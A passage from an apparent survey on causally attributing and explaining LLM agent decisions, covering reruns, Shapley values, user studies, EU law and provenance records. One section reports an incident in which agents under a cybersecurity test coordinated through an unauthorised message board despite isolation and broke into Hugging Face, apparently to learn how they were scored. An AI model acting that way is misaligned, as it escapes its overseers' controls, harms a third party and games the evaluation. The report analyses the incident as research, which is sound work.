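Even if the association is real, it doesn't establish a cause. A complicated request could make the agent lose track and also make it fail for another reason. The abstract states that tracking errors reduce success, but the paper later describes its method as mainly correlational. Its other results also include an association that shouldn't be read as cause and effect: runs with incorrect tool calls succeeded more often than runs without them (70% against 57%). On a second set of tasks, which involved browsing the web, tracking errors were slightly less common in failed runs, but only two of the 33 runs succeeded, so the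 comparison is weak.

Counting causes across many runs can also mislead if the counts aren't compared with how often each cause was present in the tests. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that 84.9% of the successful attacks they analysed had reached the agent through the response of an online service. But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered their attack this way, so the figure is not evidence that agents are particularly vulnerable to it.

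The rubric can still help an engineer find the moment when the agent confused two bookings. To find out whether the confusion caused the failure, the engineer would have to correct it in a copy of the run and let the agent continue.

### Why one rerun proves little

Moshkovich and Zeltyn (2025) point out in *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* that running an agent twice from the same starting point may produce different outcomes. Developers can reduce the randomness in a model's word choice, but this doesn't make hosted models fully repeatable, partly because rounding varies slightly with how the provider groups requests.

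Suppose the buyer agent, given the same file, passes GreenBox's case to a human in 60% of runs and asks GreenBox for the certificate in the rest. After a run that ends in a handover, a tester deletes a note from the agent's memory and reruns it once, and the agent asks for the certificate. This is weak evidence that the note caused the handover, because the agent would have asked for the certificate 40% of the time even with the note in place. If deleting the note lowers the handover rate to 30%, the agent asks for the certificate 70% of the time, so the observed result is only 1.75 times as likely as it would be if the note had no effect.

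The tester needs many runs both with and without the note. If the handover rates come out at 60% and 30%, the uncertainty depends on the number of runs:

| Runs with the note | Runs without it | Difference (percentage points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | −12 to 72 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 11 to 49 |
| 200 | 200 | 30 | 21 to 39 |

Ten runs of each kind can't rule out that the note had no effect, or even the opposite effect.

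Chance is a particular problem when one success is enough to blame a step. In *CausalFlow* (2026), an LLM proposes several corrections to a step, and the agent redoes everything after it with each one. The step counts as responsible if at least one correction leads to success. If the agent succeeds in 20% of reruns whatever the correction, an irrelevant step with five corrections has a $1-0.8^5\approx67\%$ chance of looking responsible. Five reruns with the original step unchanged would show that the corrections made no difference, because those runs would succeed just as often.

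### Choosing which step to rerun

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) starts by rerunning a step without correcting it. The software restores the situation before that step, lets the same model choose again, and continues the run to the end. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run's outcome. If a new choice often avoids the bad outcome, the original choice made a difference.

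This is a problem because rerunning a step also reruns every later one. Suppose the buyer agent writes a search request, then decides whether to reject GreenBox, and finally writes a letter. It rejects GreenBox in 30% of runs, and the other two steps don't affect that decision. In the run being investigated, it rejected GreenBox.

| First step chosen again | Rejections in reruns |
|---|---:|
| Wording the search | 30% |
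| Deciding | 30% |
| Writing the letter | 100% |

The wording of the search seems to matter as much as the decision, but only because the agent also makes the decision again in those reruns. Shah therefore blames the *latest* step at which choosing again still changes the outcome, with a confidence interval for the change that excludes zero, which here is the decision. After this "point of commitment", nothing the agent is likely to do changes the result.

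A tester who only lets the agent choose again will look for causes among its choices and miss those that stay the same in every rerun, such as a limitation in one of its tools. The search tool can't read GreenBox's scanned certificate, so the agent will receive "no certificate found" however often it repeats the search. To test whether that result mattered, the tester has to replace it with "certificate found". Shah's software allows this, and it can also force a particular action, edit the earlier conversation or substitute another model.

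Sometimes two steps share responsibility. Suppose a company pays a false invoice only if a buyer agent and a checking agent both miss the error, and each misses it 30% of the time. Both missed it in the run under investigation. Rerunning from the buyer agent's step lowers the chance of payment from 100% to 9%, an effect of 91 points, while rerunning from the checking agent's step lowers it to 30%, an effect of 70 points. Added together, the two steps seem to account for 161 points, but the total effect can't exceed 91.

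Shapley values, the rule behind SHAP, divide the 91 points fairly. If the checking agent's choice is still open, fixing the buyer agent's mistake in place raises the chance of payment from 9% to 30%. If the checking agent's mistake is already fixed in place, it raises the chance from 30% to 100%. The buyer agent's share is the average:

$$\phi_{\text{buyer}}=\tfrac{1}{2}(0.30-0.09)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.30)=0.455$$

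The checking agent has the same share. Shah tested the software on an artificial case with the same structure and obtained 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct values. So far, he has validated the method only on such artificial cases.

Reruns take a lot of computation. Rerunning a 20-step run 50 times from each step takes 1,000 partial runs, about as much work as 525 complete ones. Reruns also need simulated tools, since a tester can't send GreenBox a new rejection or pay an invoice every time.

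### Restoring the situation before the step

A rerun is a fair test only if it starts from the same situation the agent was in. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this using a fixed program instead of an LLM, so that any differences could only come from the environment. They saved 24 situations in which tools sometimes failed at random, restored each one several times, and compared what happened next with the original run.

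The restored copies always matched each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files matched exactly, but they didn't include the computer's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined when the next tool would fail. Saving that position too eliminated all the differences.

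Researchers would have missed the problem if they had compared the copies only with each other, or compared only the final results, which were the same in every case. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how often an unchanged rerun matches the original, which none of the rerun methods they reviewed does. Reruns of hosted LLMs may never match exactly. If so, researchers can check whether unchanged reruns produce each outcome about as often as uninterrupted runs do.

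The tester also has to decide whether to change what the agent has read or what has happened. Suppose an agent deletes a supplier's record by mistake and later fails to pay the supplier. If the tester removes the deletion from the conversation but leaves the database as it is, the agent will still find no record. That rerun tests the effect of knowing about the deletion. To test the effect of the deletion itself, the tester has to restart the run from a point before the deletion, or restore the record as well as editing the conversation.

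Small changes to the conversation can greatly affect what a model does. In one experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, researchers took a wrong claim from the model's own reasoning and put it, word for word, in a message from a user, a tool or the model's memory. The model then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often.

### Removing a step without a rerun

If software can read a model's probabilities, it can estimate the effect of an earlier step without running the agent again. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* tests two such methods. Leave-one-out removes one component, such as a user message or a tool result, and measures how much less likely the agent's actual next action becomes. If $y$ is the action, $|y|$ its length in tokens, $\tau$ the trajectory before it and $c_i$ the component, the score is

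$$s_i=\frac{\log p(y\mid\tau)-\log p(y\mid\tau\setminus c_i)}{|y|}$$

The incremental method reveals the trajectory one component at a time and measures how much each addition raises the probability of the action.

The benchmark contains 1,351 trajectories, in which the agent carried out its task, did something unsafe or refused a request. LLMs helped to label the main cause of each action. The researchers scored 1,349 of the trajectories by how often a method ranked the labelled cause first:

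| Action | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
|---|---:|---:|
| Carrying out the task | 62.1% | 37.2% |
| Unsafe action | 34.1% | 54.1% |
| Refusal | 15.4% | 69.7% |
| All | 36.9% | 53.7% |

The paper concludes that actions which carry out the task are consistently easier to explain, but they were the hardest for leave-one-out. One possible reason is again the problem of backup causes. The agent's later messages often repeat the user's request, so removing the original request hardly changes the next action, even though that request started the run.

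For unsafe actions, leave-one-out also did worse when the labelled cause was further from the action. It ranked that cause first in 85.2% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action, but in 36.8% when other components came between them. According to the paper, some trajectories have plausible causes other than the labelled one, so its scores measure agreement with the labels, which weren't based on reruns.

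### Effects that pass through other agents

When several agents act together, changing one agent's action can change what the others do. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses simulation to account for this. Its system, CEMA, explains the decisions of self-driving cars. CEMA needs only a model that can simulate how traffic might develop, not a causal graph.

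Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. The system goes back to a moment before the decision, simulates many alternatives and looks for factors that make the lane change more likely. If the car changes lanes in 45 of 50 simulations where the vehicle ahead slows down, and in 10 of 50 where it doesn't, the slowing vehicle is probably an important cause. This is better evidence than the same pattern in an event log, because the simulation produces the alternatives. But if the other drivers in the simulation behave unrealistically, the explanation could be wrong.

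In Gyevnar and colleagues' tests, CEMA correctly identified the causes even with many other vehicles on the road. Participants in a user study rated its explanations as highly as good ones written by people. To use this approach for the buyer agent, a company would need a realistic simulation of its suppliers and the other agents.

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of an action's effect passes through particular agents. Suppose the buyer agent warns a legal agent about GreenBox. The company rejects GreenBox in 80% of runs with the warning and 20% without it, so the warning's total effect is 60 percentage points. To isolate the legal agent's part, the tester removes the warning but makes the legal agent act as it would have after receiving it. If the company now rejects GreenBox in 65% of runs, 45 of the 60 points can pass through the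 legal agent alone. The rest might come from the buyer agent becoming more cautious after its own warning. In general, the agents' separate effects needn't add up to the total, because their reactions can reinforce each other.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also define a version of their measure for a run that has already happened, give conditions under which it can be calculated, and test an algorithm for it in simulations that include the treatment of sepsis. Unlike Who&When, their measure doesn't require a single responsible agent, so the buyer agent's warning and the legal agent's response can both have mattered. Which of them acted wrongly is a separate question that depends on the rules each had to follow.

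### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in a report published that August. About 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

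The agents could have broken in to steal the answers to the test or to find out how it was scored. The break-in alone doesn't show which, so an investigator has to look at what the agents wrote beforehand, what they searched for and how they used what they found. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scoring.

The words "seemed" and "primarily" allow for other motives, and a conclusion about the attack as a whole doesn't establish why each of the 700 agents took part. The agents could read each other's messages, so a hundred agents repeating one agent's reason would not be a hundred independent pieces of evidence. An agent's stated reasoning also doesn't always include the real reason.

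Researchers could also place new agents in a sealed simulation and tell half of them exactly how the scoring works. If the informed agents tried to break in less often than the others, that would support METR's conclusion about the motive, though it couldn't show what led any particular agent to join the attack in July.

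## Making explanations interpretable to people

The last of the four properties of a good explanation is that whoever receives it should be able to interpret it. For people, this means being able to draw correct conclusions from it. Liking it or finding it clear is not enough. A complete explanation may still be hard to interpret. If an investigator established exactly why one of the 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, the full answer might run to hundreds of messages, and few of the people who wanted it could use it in that form.

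### Contrasts, selected causes and conversation

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He argues that most explainable AI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good, and that the experts who understand a model best are poorly suited to judge which explanations help lay users.

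Miller finds that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, which he calls the *foil*. GreenBox might ask the agent, "Why did you pass us to a human buyer?" If GreenBox expected the agent to accept its offer, the agent should answer that GreenBox's total of 4.05 was below 5.0. If GreenBox expected a request for the missing certificate, the agent should answer that bidding had closed and the rules then forbid it to ask a single supplier for documents. Both answers are true, but only the one that addresses GreenBox's foil answers its question.

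People also expect an explanation to give one or two causes, not all of them, and cognitive biases affect which ones they pick. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities. Telling GreenBox that 90% of offers without a certificate go to a human buyer would only make it ask why. Finally, explaining is social, like a conversation, so the explainer has to consider what the other person already believes.

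These findings describe the explanations people expect from each other, which may not be the ones that serve them best. An explainer that always picked the cause people find most natural could reproduce their biases.

### One causal chain, three readers

With the cap on the compliance score from the earlier example, six steps led to GreenBox's result:

1. GreenBox sends its ISO certificate as a scanned image.
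2. The search tool cannot read the scan and reports that there is no certificate.
3. Because of a note in its memory, the agent gives GreenBox 3 for compliance instead of 7.
4. The total comes to 4.05 instead of 5.05.
5. The total is below the threshold of 5.0, so the agent does not accept the offer.
6. The agent passes the case to a human buyer.

GreenBox is in much the same position as a customer whose application has failed. It wants to know what to do next, while the process manager and the auditor have other decisions to make:

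| Reader | Decision | Answer | Steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GreenBox | What to send next time | "Our search tool could not read your scanned certificate. With a readable one, your total would have been 5.05, and you needed 5.0." | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Process manager | What to repair | "The search tool reported a scanned certificate as missing, and a memory note then capped the score. Without this, the offer would have passed and no human buyer would have had to look at it." | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 |
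| Auditor | Whether the agent treated GreenBox correctly | "GreenBox sent a scanned certificate, but the tool reported none. The agent applied the cap of 3 in its memory note. The total of 4.05 was below the threshold, so the agent passed the case on." | All |

Shortening an explanation makes it less complete and can also make it unsound. GreenBox's answer skips the steps between the scan and the result, so it is sound only if the result depends on the scan. It does, because a readable certificate would have raised the total to 5.05.

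Suppose GreenBox had scored 4 for price instead of 5. Its total would have been 3.75, or 4.75 with a readable certificate. The scan would still have lowered the total, and the low total would still have led to the handover. But the agent would have passed the case on even with a readable certificate, so "we passed your case on because we could not read your scan" would be false. An explainer that cuts the middle of a true causal chain therefore has to check that the shorter claim is still true.

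The manager's answer is also limited because it covers only one offer. A claim that scans usually send offers to a human buyer would need evidence from many runs. The auditor's answer is correct that the agent applied a memory note, but such a note is not necessarily company policy, so the auditor would have to find out who wrote it.

### Explanations from beliefs, goals and preferences

An explainer can only select from the causes it has. Some agents represent these causes in terms that people already use to explain their own actions. A *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) agent, for example, has beliefs about its surroundings, desires (its goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). It chooses among plans that programmers have usually written in advance.

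Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, follow the psychologist Bertram Malle, who found that people explain their choices by citing beliefs, desires and *valuings*, which express a liking or dislike. In their example, Jo, an academic visiting another university, has three ways to get coffee. The kitchen machine makes free but bad coffee and requires a staff card. Ann's machine makes good, free coffee, but Jo can use it only when Ann is in her office. The shop sells very good coffee.

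The program stores these options as a tree, with the goal at the top, the options below it and single actions at the bottom. If someone asks why the agent went to the shop, the program collects the condition that made this option possible (the agent had money), the conditions that ruled out others (Ann was away) and the preference that decided between the rest (the shop had better coffee than the kitchen). The program can also add the goal, any earlier attempt that failed and any later step the action prepared for.

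Like the shop robot's explanations, these should be sound because the structure that selects the actions also supplies the reasons. An LLM agent doesn't choose from such a tree, so the beliefs and preferences it states may have had no effect on its choice.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) adds foils, the alternatives a questioner has in mind. Suppose the agent takes its own staff card and gets coffee from the kitchen. When someone asks why it took its own card, the original method gives six reasons, including that Ann was away and that the agent preferred the kitchen to the shop. When someone asks why it took its own card *instead of a colleague's*, only two reasons remain, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

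The new method removes the goals and conditions that the two actions share. It also assumes that the person accepts everything the agent did earlier, because otherwise they would have asked about that. If the person names no foil, the method combines the answers for every alternative the agent could have started at that point. In tests on 1,000 randomly generated trees, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length once the full explanation exceeded ten reasons.

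### A rover in a nuclear store

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes a robot design built around a BDI agent. The agent makes the high-level decisions, such as where to go next, while machine learning handles only narrower functions, such as recognising objects in images. All the robot's information passes through, or is copied to, a "Central Executive", which contains the agent and a separate explainer. The explainer can therefore look up which sensor reading produced a belief and which belief triggered a plan.

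In the paper's example, a rover measures radiation in a store of nuclear waste. On its way to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, it reports the obstacle and the rule against collisions. An inspector can also ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X. The explainer then has the agent evaluate that instruction without carrying it out, and reports that X is too close to a storage drum. Answering this second kind of question would probably require changes to the agent's reasoning cycle.

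Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that the rover could also show the operator an image of the obstacle. This would be particularly useful if the image software had mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, because the operator could see the mistake. They also recommend shorter explanations in emergencies, when reading a long one could delay a decision. The researchers had not yet implemented their design or tested it with users.

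### What people preferred and what they trusted

Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of a coffee choice. The two they ranked highest either combined preferences with beliefs or gave a specific preference, such as "better than the kitchen and cheaper than the shop". They ranked a list of beliefs lower, along with a goal paired with the beliefs that made the action possible.

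In *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023) repeated the exercise with an imaginary phone assistant that unexpectedly buys its user a bus ticket. The favourite explanation again combined beliefs and preferences: no bicycle was available, the user had money, the bus was the fastest way home, and the assistant believed speed mattered most to the user. Including a preference multiplied the odds that people would favour an explanation by about eleven. Explanations with only one type of reason did not do best, which counts against earlier systems that gave a single belief or goal.

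In these surveys, people rated and ranked texts. They could agree that they understood an explanation, but no question tested whether they did.

For the 2026 study, Winikoff recruited people online and divided them into three groups, which received full explanations, contrastive explanations or no explanations. Everyone read about three decisions by a pancake-making robot and three by a search-and-rescue drone. He kept 104 of the 161 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

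The contrastive group trusted both systems more than the full-explanation group did. On a five-point scale, its median ratings were 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone, compared with 3.0 and 3.17 for the full-explanation group. The full-explanation group's two figures are reversed in a later passage of the paper. Both differences between the groups were statistically significant (p = 0.009 and p = 0.042).

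But neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. For two of the six decisions, people who read the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that a long or complex explanation may reduce confidence.

People's preferences did not follow the same pattern. When everyone saw both versions side by side, they favoured the contrastive one for two decisions and the full one for another two, with no clear preference for the rest. In one case, the contrastive explanation gave the reason the robot had used a spatula instead of tossing the pancake. Winikoff suspects that few people had expected a toss, so the explanation left out the information they wanted, that the pancake was ready to turn. He recommends letting users name the foil.

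Contrastive explanations also raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but only for one decision out of six (p = 0.041). With six independent tests, the chance that at least one would reach that level by luck is over 20%, so the study provides very little evidence about understanding, though it provides fair evidence about trust.

### How SAX4BPM writes an explanation

A company that has only an event log lacks a goal tree from which to read off reasons. The SAX4BPM software of Fahland and colleagues works with the log instead. It extracts three kinds of information and has an LLM, in this case GPT-4, turn them into text:

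| Input | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Process model | Which activity follows which, and how often | Process discovery |
| Causal model | Which activity's timing depends on which | LiNGAM |
| Attribute ranking | How strongly each attribute of an activity is associated with the outcome | SHAP or LIME |

The software puts these into the prompt as structured lists, followed by the user's question. Before it makes the ranking, it can use the methods of Amit and colleagues to add circumstances from outside the log and to exclude runs that are impossible under the process model.

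In a simulated process, officers issue parking fines. If a car is in a dangerous place, they submit an extended fine and call a tow truck. The user asks why such cases take so long. The truck always arrives after the officer has submitted the fine, so the process model puts the two in sequence. The causal model shows that both depend on the check for danger, not on each other. The ranking gives 0.9 to filling out the dangerous circumstances, 0.6 to the choice of towing company and 0.2 to the driver's credit.

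Given only the process model, the LLM could claim that a faster fine would bring the truck sooner. The causal model provides the information needed to avoid that mistake, but the LLM may still use it incorrectly.

### The SAX4BPM user study

Fahland and colleagues tested whether more input led to explanations that people rated more highly. They recruited graduate students in Eindhoven, employees of IBM Research and users of Reddit, and analysed 47 responses. Each person rated one explanation for each of three processes. The participants were in two groups, whose explanations came from different inputs:

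| Process | Smaller input | Added input |
|---|---|---|
| Late pizza deliveries | Attribute ranking | Process model |
| Slow parking fines | Process model and attribute ranking | Causal model |
| Slow loan approvals | Process model | Causal model |

Before rating an explanation, participants read a description of the process and a correct explanation written by the researchers. They then rated their agreement with 24 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Nine statements concerned *fidelity*, divided into completeness, soundness and whether the text gave reasons. Another nine concerned *interpretability*, divided into clarity, compactness and whether the explanation made sense to the reader. The last six measured trust in the LLM and curiosity about the problem.

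The researchers started with 40 statements, had three panels of five judges sort them by topic, reworded the ambiguous ones and kept the best. Answers within each main scale were consistent (Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency, was 0.81 for fidelity and 0.80 for interpretability). Only the answers to the statements about compactness had poor consistency, with an alpha of 0.49.

Both ratings record what people perceived. A high fidelity score means that people thought the text matched the explanation they had just read. Their ratings are more informative than guesses made without that explanation, but few users of a real system will have a correct explanation to compare the text with.

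### Did better fidelity cost interpretability?

The paper concludes that the added inputs raised perceived fidelity but lowered perceived interpretability, and that trust and curiosity moderated the effect on fidelity. If so, two of the desired properties can conflict, since an explanation that reflects causal dependencies would be harder to interpret. The statistics only partly support these conclusions.

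A direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference in fidelity for any of the processes (p-values from 0.107 to 0.16). Interpretability differed significantly only for parking fines. A further analysis that included trust and curiosity gave significant results for both ratings in all three processes, but it tested the added input together with trust and curiosity. Trust alone strongly predicted the ratings, so the combined test could be significant even if the added input had no effect.

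The published averages and standard errors, adjusted for trust and curiosity, allow a rough estimate of the effect of the added input alone. The table shows the change in points on the seven-point scale, with approximate 95% intervals:

| Process | Fidelity | Interpretability |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pizza deliveries | +0.62 (−0.01 to 1.25) | −0.12 (−0.60 to 0.36) |
| Parking fines | +0.31 (−0.25 to 0.87) | −1.28 (−1.78 to −0.78) |
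| Loan approvals | +0.37 (−0.03 to 0.77) | −0.04 (−0.54 to 0.46) |

Fidelity ratings rose for all three processes, so a real improvement is plausible, but the result for any single process is not enough to establish one. Interpretability clearly fell for parking fines and hardly changed for the other two. Before the adjustment, interpretability for loans was slightly higher with the causal model (3.31 against 3.25).

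The parking result is also uncertain because the paper's overview of the experiment and its description of the procedure disagree about which group received the causal model. The table above follows the overview, which fits the paper's conclusion. If the description of the procedure is right, both signs for parking fines reverse, and the causal model made the explanation easier to interpret. The detailed averages also appear to contain an error, since two rows for pizza deliveries are identical to those for loans and don't match the overall pizza scores.

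The claim that trust *moderates* the effect requires evidence that the causal model improves ratings more among people who trust the LLM than among people who don't. The paper doesn't report this comparison. It does show that people who trusted the LLM gave higher ratings, but participants rated their trust after reading the explanation, so a good explanation may also have increased their trust.

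Everyone in a group read the same text about parking fines, so the ratings can't separate the effect of the causal model from the effect of the particular sentences GPT-4 wrote. Researchers could test whether the two properties conflict by generating many explanations from each input, or by having the LLM express the same causal content at several lengths. Fahland and colleagues suggest asking for two or three sentences without loss of accuracy, but they did not include such an instruction in the experiment.

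### Testing understanding

A better test of interpretability would ask people to use the explanation. After reading about parking fines, they could answer "If officers submitted the extended fine sooner, would the tow truck arrive sooner?" The correct answer is no. If more people got it right with the causal model, the explanation would be more interpretable by this test, even if they rated the text as less clear.

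One of the works that Fahland and colleagues reviewed measures interpretability partly by how many questions about the situation people answer correctly. The reviewers thought ratings of soundness and comprehensibility already covered this, so they didn't adopt the measure. But how easy people find a text may not match how accurately they understand it.

The type of question an explanation answers also matters. Winikoff describes a study of automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did make people significantly better at deciding who was accountable for a collision or near miss. An auditor might therefore benefit from an explanation that doesn't help an engineer understand the system better.

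### Catching a wrong decision

People also need explanations to judge whether to accept what an agent has done. *Overreliance* means accepting the agent's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right. An explanation can change both at once, so researchers have to measure them separately.

Suppose a human buyer reviews 100 of the agent's scores, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Persuasive explanations make the buyer more willing to accept all of them:

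| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Right scores accepted | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong scores rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

With explanations, the buyer makes more correct decisions but catches fewer than half as many errors. If the agent worsened and half of its scores were wrong, the buyer's same habits would lead to about 58 correct decisions with explanations and 65 without. Researchers who reported only the overall success rate could recommend explanations that leave the buyer worse off when the agent fails.

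Neither the studies by Winikoff and his co-authors nor the one on SAX4BPM asked people to separate right decisions from wrong ones. The 2026 study comes closest, because it asked whether the system had done what it should. Winikoff describes the systems in it as trustworthy, so the lower confidence after full explanations looks like a step towards underreliance. He also cites research by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations. Lower confidence is an advantage only when the system's decision is wrong, and an experiment without wrong decisions can't show whether explanations lower confidence in those cases.

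Explanations are likely to help most when the reader can check them. GreenBox knows whether it sent a certificate, the rover's operator can compare the claimed obstacle with the image, and a buyer who knows the scoring weights can recompute the total.

None of this helps with a bare judgement such as "the timeline is unconvincing, so I gave it a 4". To check it, the buyer would have to read and score the offer again, which is as much work as having no explanation. A fluent justification might even discourage the buyer from checking. To test this, researchers could plant errors in some of the agent's scores, give some buyers explanations with links to the evidence and others explanations without links, and count how many right and wrong scores each group accepts.

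### What EU law requires

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a legal right to an explanation of decisions that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, the explanation must clearly and meaningfully describe the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation, not the company that built it.

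The article covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the act, except for safety components in critical infrastructure. The list includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. The article could therefore cover an agent that rejects job applicants, but probably not one that selects suppliers.

The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The act originally set a general date of 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the new date applies to the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so its date may not have changed. But Section 1 contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and it is doubtful whether a rejected applicant could rely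 on Article 86 before those rules apply.

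## Making explanations interpretable to other agents

GreenBox may use a software agent to deal with its customers. If that agent receives the low score, it needs to know the reason for it to choose well between resending the certificate, disputing the result and bidding elsewhere. Calvanese and colleagues' fourth property covers digital agents as well as people, but they don't propose a way to test whether software has interpreted an explanation correctly.

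### Why one agent would ask another

Calvanese et al. and Fettke et al. both expect agents that understand each other to resolve misalignments without calling a human. Suppose a legal agent notices that the buyer agent marks down some suppliers who did send certificates. If it knows only the scores, it can do little more than alert someone. But the legal agent can convert the scans to text before the buyer agent sees them if it also knows that the search tool can't read scans.

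An explanation can also help an agent decide whether to rely on a result. A finance agent about to remove GreenBox from the approved supplier list should treat "the certificate has expired" differently from "the search tool found no certificate".

An agent sometimes needs an explanation so that it can repair its own plan. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer et al., 2019) describes roadworks where a controller tells a car to stop although the road ahead looks free. The reason is that a car is coming the other way and an emergency vehicle has also registered to pass. In the paper's example, the driver receives this explanation, but the recipient can also be software, such as a route planner that could use it to estimate the delay and decide whether to take a detour.

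In Blumreiter and colleagues' framework, a system monitors its behaviour, detects that something needs explaining, builds an explanation in an intermediate format and then translates it for the recipient. The translation depends on a model of the recipient's preferences, such as format and level of detail. The driver could therefore receive a sentence and the route planner a data file with the same content.

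### Three tests for a software explainee

Asking an LLM agent whether it understood an explanation is a poor test, because it can say yes either way. Three other tests measure what the agent can do with the explanation:

- **Prediction:** can it predict what the explainer will do next, or in a similar case?
- **Checking:** can it tell which claims in the explanation are true?
- **Response:** does it choose an action that achieves its goal?

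If the supplier agent learns about the cap and the search tool, it should predict a compliance score of 3 for another scanned certificate and 7 for a readable one. A tester can run the buyer agent on both certificates to check these predictions. To test whether the supplier agent can check the explanation, the tester can make one claim in it false and see whether the agent finds the error. The correct response to the original explanation is to send a readable certificate, not to offer a discount that GreenBox didn't need to give.

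An agent can pass one test and fail another. For example, an agent told "Send your certificate as a text document" could respond correctly without being able to predict a single score. An agent that knows the whole scoring rule might predict every score but have no way to check whether the search took place.

Testers should also include a group of agents that receive no explanation, since two agents built on the same LLM may predict each other well simply because they tend to behave alike.

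### What a machine-readable explanation needs

The explanation that Fettke and colleagues print for GreenBox is already in JSON, a text format with named fields. Software can easily extract the total and the threshold, and an agent that knew the weights could find the impossible figures by arithmetic. But one of the reasons reads "No ISO cert", which could mean either that the offer contains no certificate or that the agent didn't find one. To remove such ambiguities, an explanation needs four things:

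- **A shared vocabulary.** Both agents must mean the same thing by "compliance score" or "certificate". Calvanese and colleagues list several languages and protocols for this, including the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard for describing things and the relations between them.
- **Identifiers.** "Search result 3 in run 1041" tells the recipient which record to retrieve, provided it has access.
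- **Explicit relations.** "Because" can mean that the search result affected the score or that a rule required the score, so the explanation should specify which.
- **A stated degree of certainty.** The explainer should give its basis, for example that the score rose in 48 of 50 reruns with a readable certificate. Another agent can check that figure, but not a bare claim to be 95% confident.

The basis for an agent's answer matters because an LLM's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) warns that filtering answers by confidence may make agents more likely to conform blindly to each other.

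### GreenBox's score in PROV

PROV is a vocabulary for *provenance*, the record of where something came from. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) designed it so that different systems could exchange such records. *PROV-DM* defines three basic types. An *entity* is a thing, such as a file or an idea. An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened. *PROV-O* (2013) expresses the same model in a formal language for the web.

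Part of GreenBox's case could look like this in PROV's compact notation:

```
entity(offer)
entity(search_result, [prov:value="no certificate found"])
entity(memory_note)
entity(rival_bid)
entity(compliance_score, [prov:value="3"])
activity(search)
activity(scoring)
agent(buyer_agent)

used(search, offer)
wasGeneratedBy(search_result, search)
used(scoring, search_result)
used(scoring, memory_note)
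used(scoring, rival_bid)
wasGeneratedBy(compliance_score, scoring)
wasAssociatedWith(scoring, buyer_agent)

wasDerivedFrom(compliance_score, search_result)
wasDerivedFrom(compliance_score, memory_note)
```

The supplier agent can trace the score back to the search result, and from there to the offer. The recorded value, "no certificate found", also avoids the ambiguity of "No ISO cert".

If the record is accurate, the lines with "used" show that the scoring step used the search result, the memory note and the rival's bid. Like any log of what an agent read, they don't show that any of these affected the score. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint, but people wouldn't normally say that the painting derived from it.

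In the last two lines, the explainer claims an actual influence on the score. PROV requires a chain of use and generation for such a claim but doesn't specify how to establish the influence. The scoring step has the same "used" relation to both the memory note and the rival's bid, so the supplier agent has to trust the explainer's claim that only the note influenced the score.

Provenance is better at ruling causes out than at establishing them. By W3C's definition, an entity can't affect an activity before the activity starts to use it. If GreenBox sent a readable certificate an hour after the scoring ended, the certificate can't have affected that score. This reasoning fails if the record omits something the agent read.

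PROV's core relations also don't cover rules. An association can name a *plan*, a set of steps that an agent intended to follow, but not an obligation or a prohibition. In the record above, the note that imposed the cap is just another entity that the scoring step used. A company would have to extend the vocabulary to record that the note required a score of at most 3, and to add the results of reruns.

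### What PROV-AGENT adds

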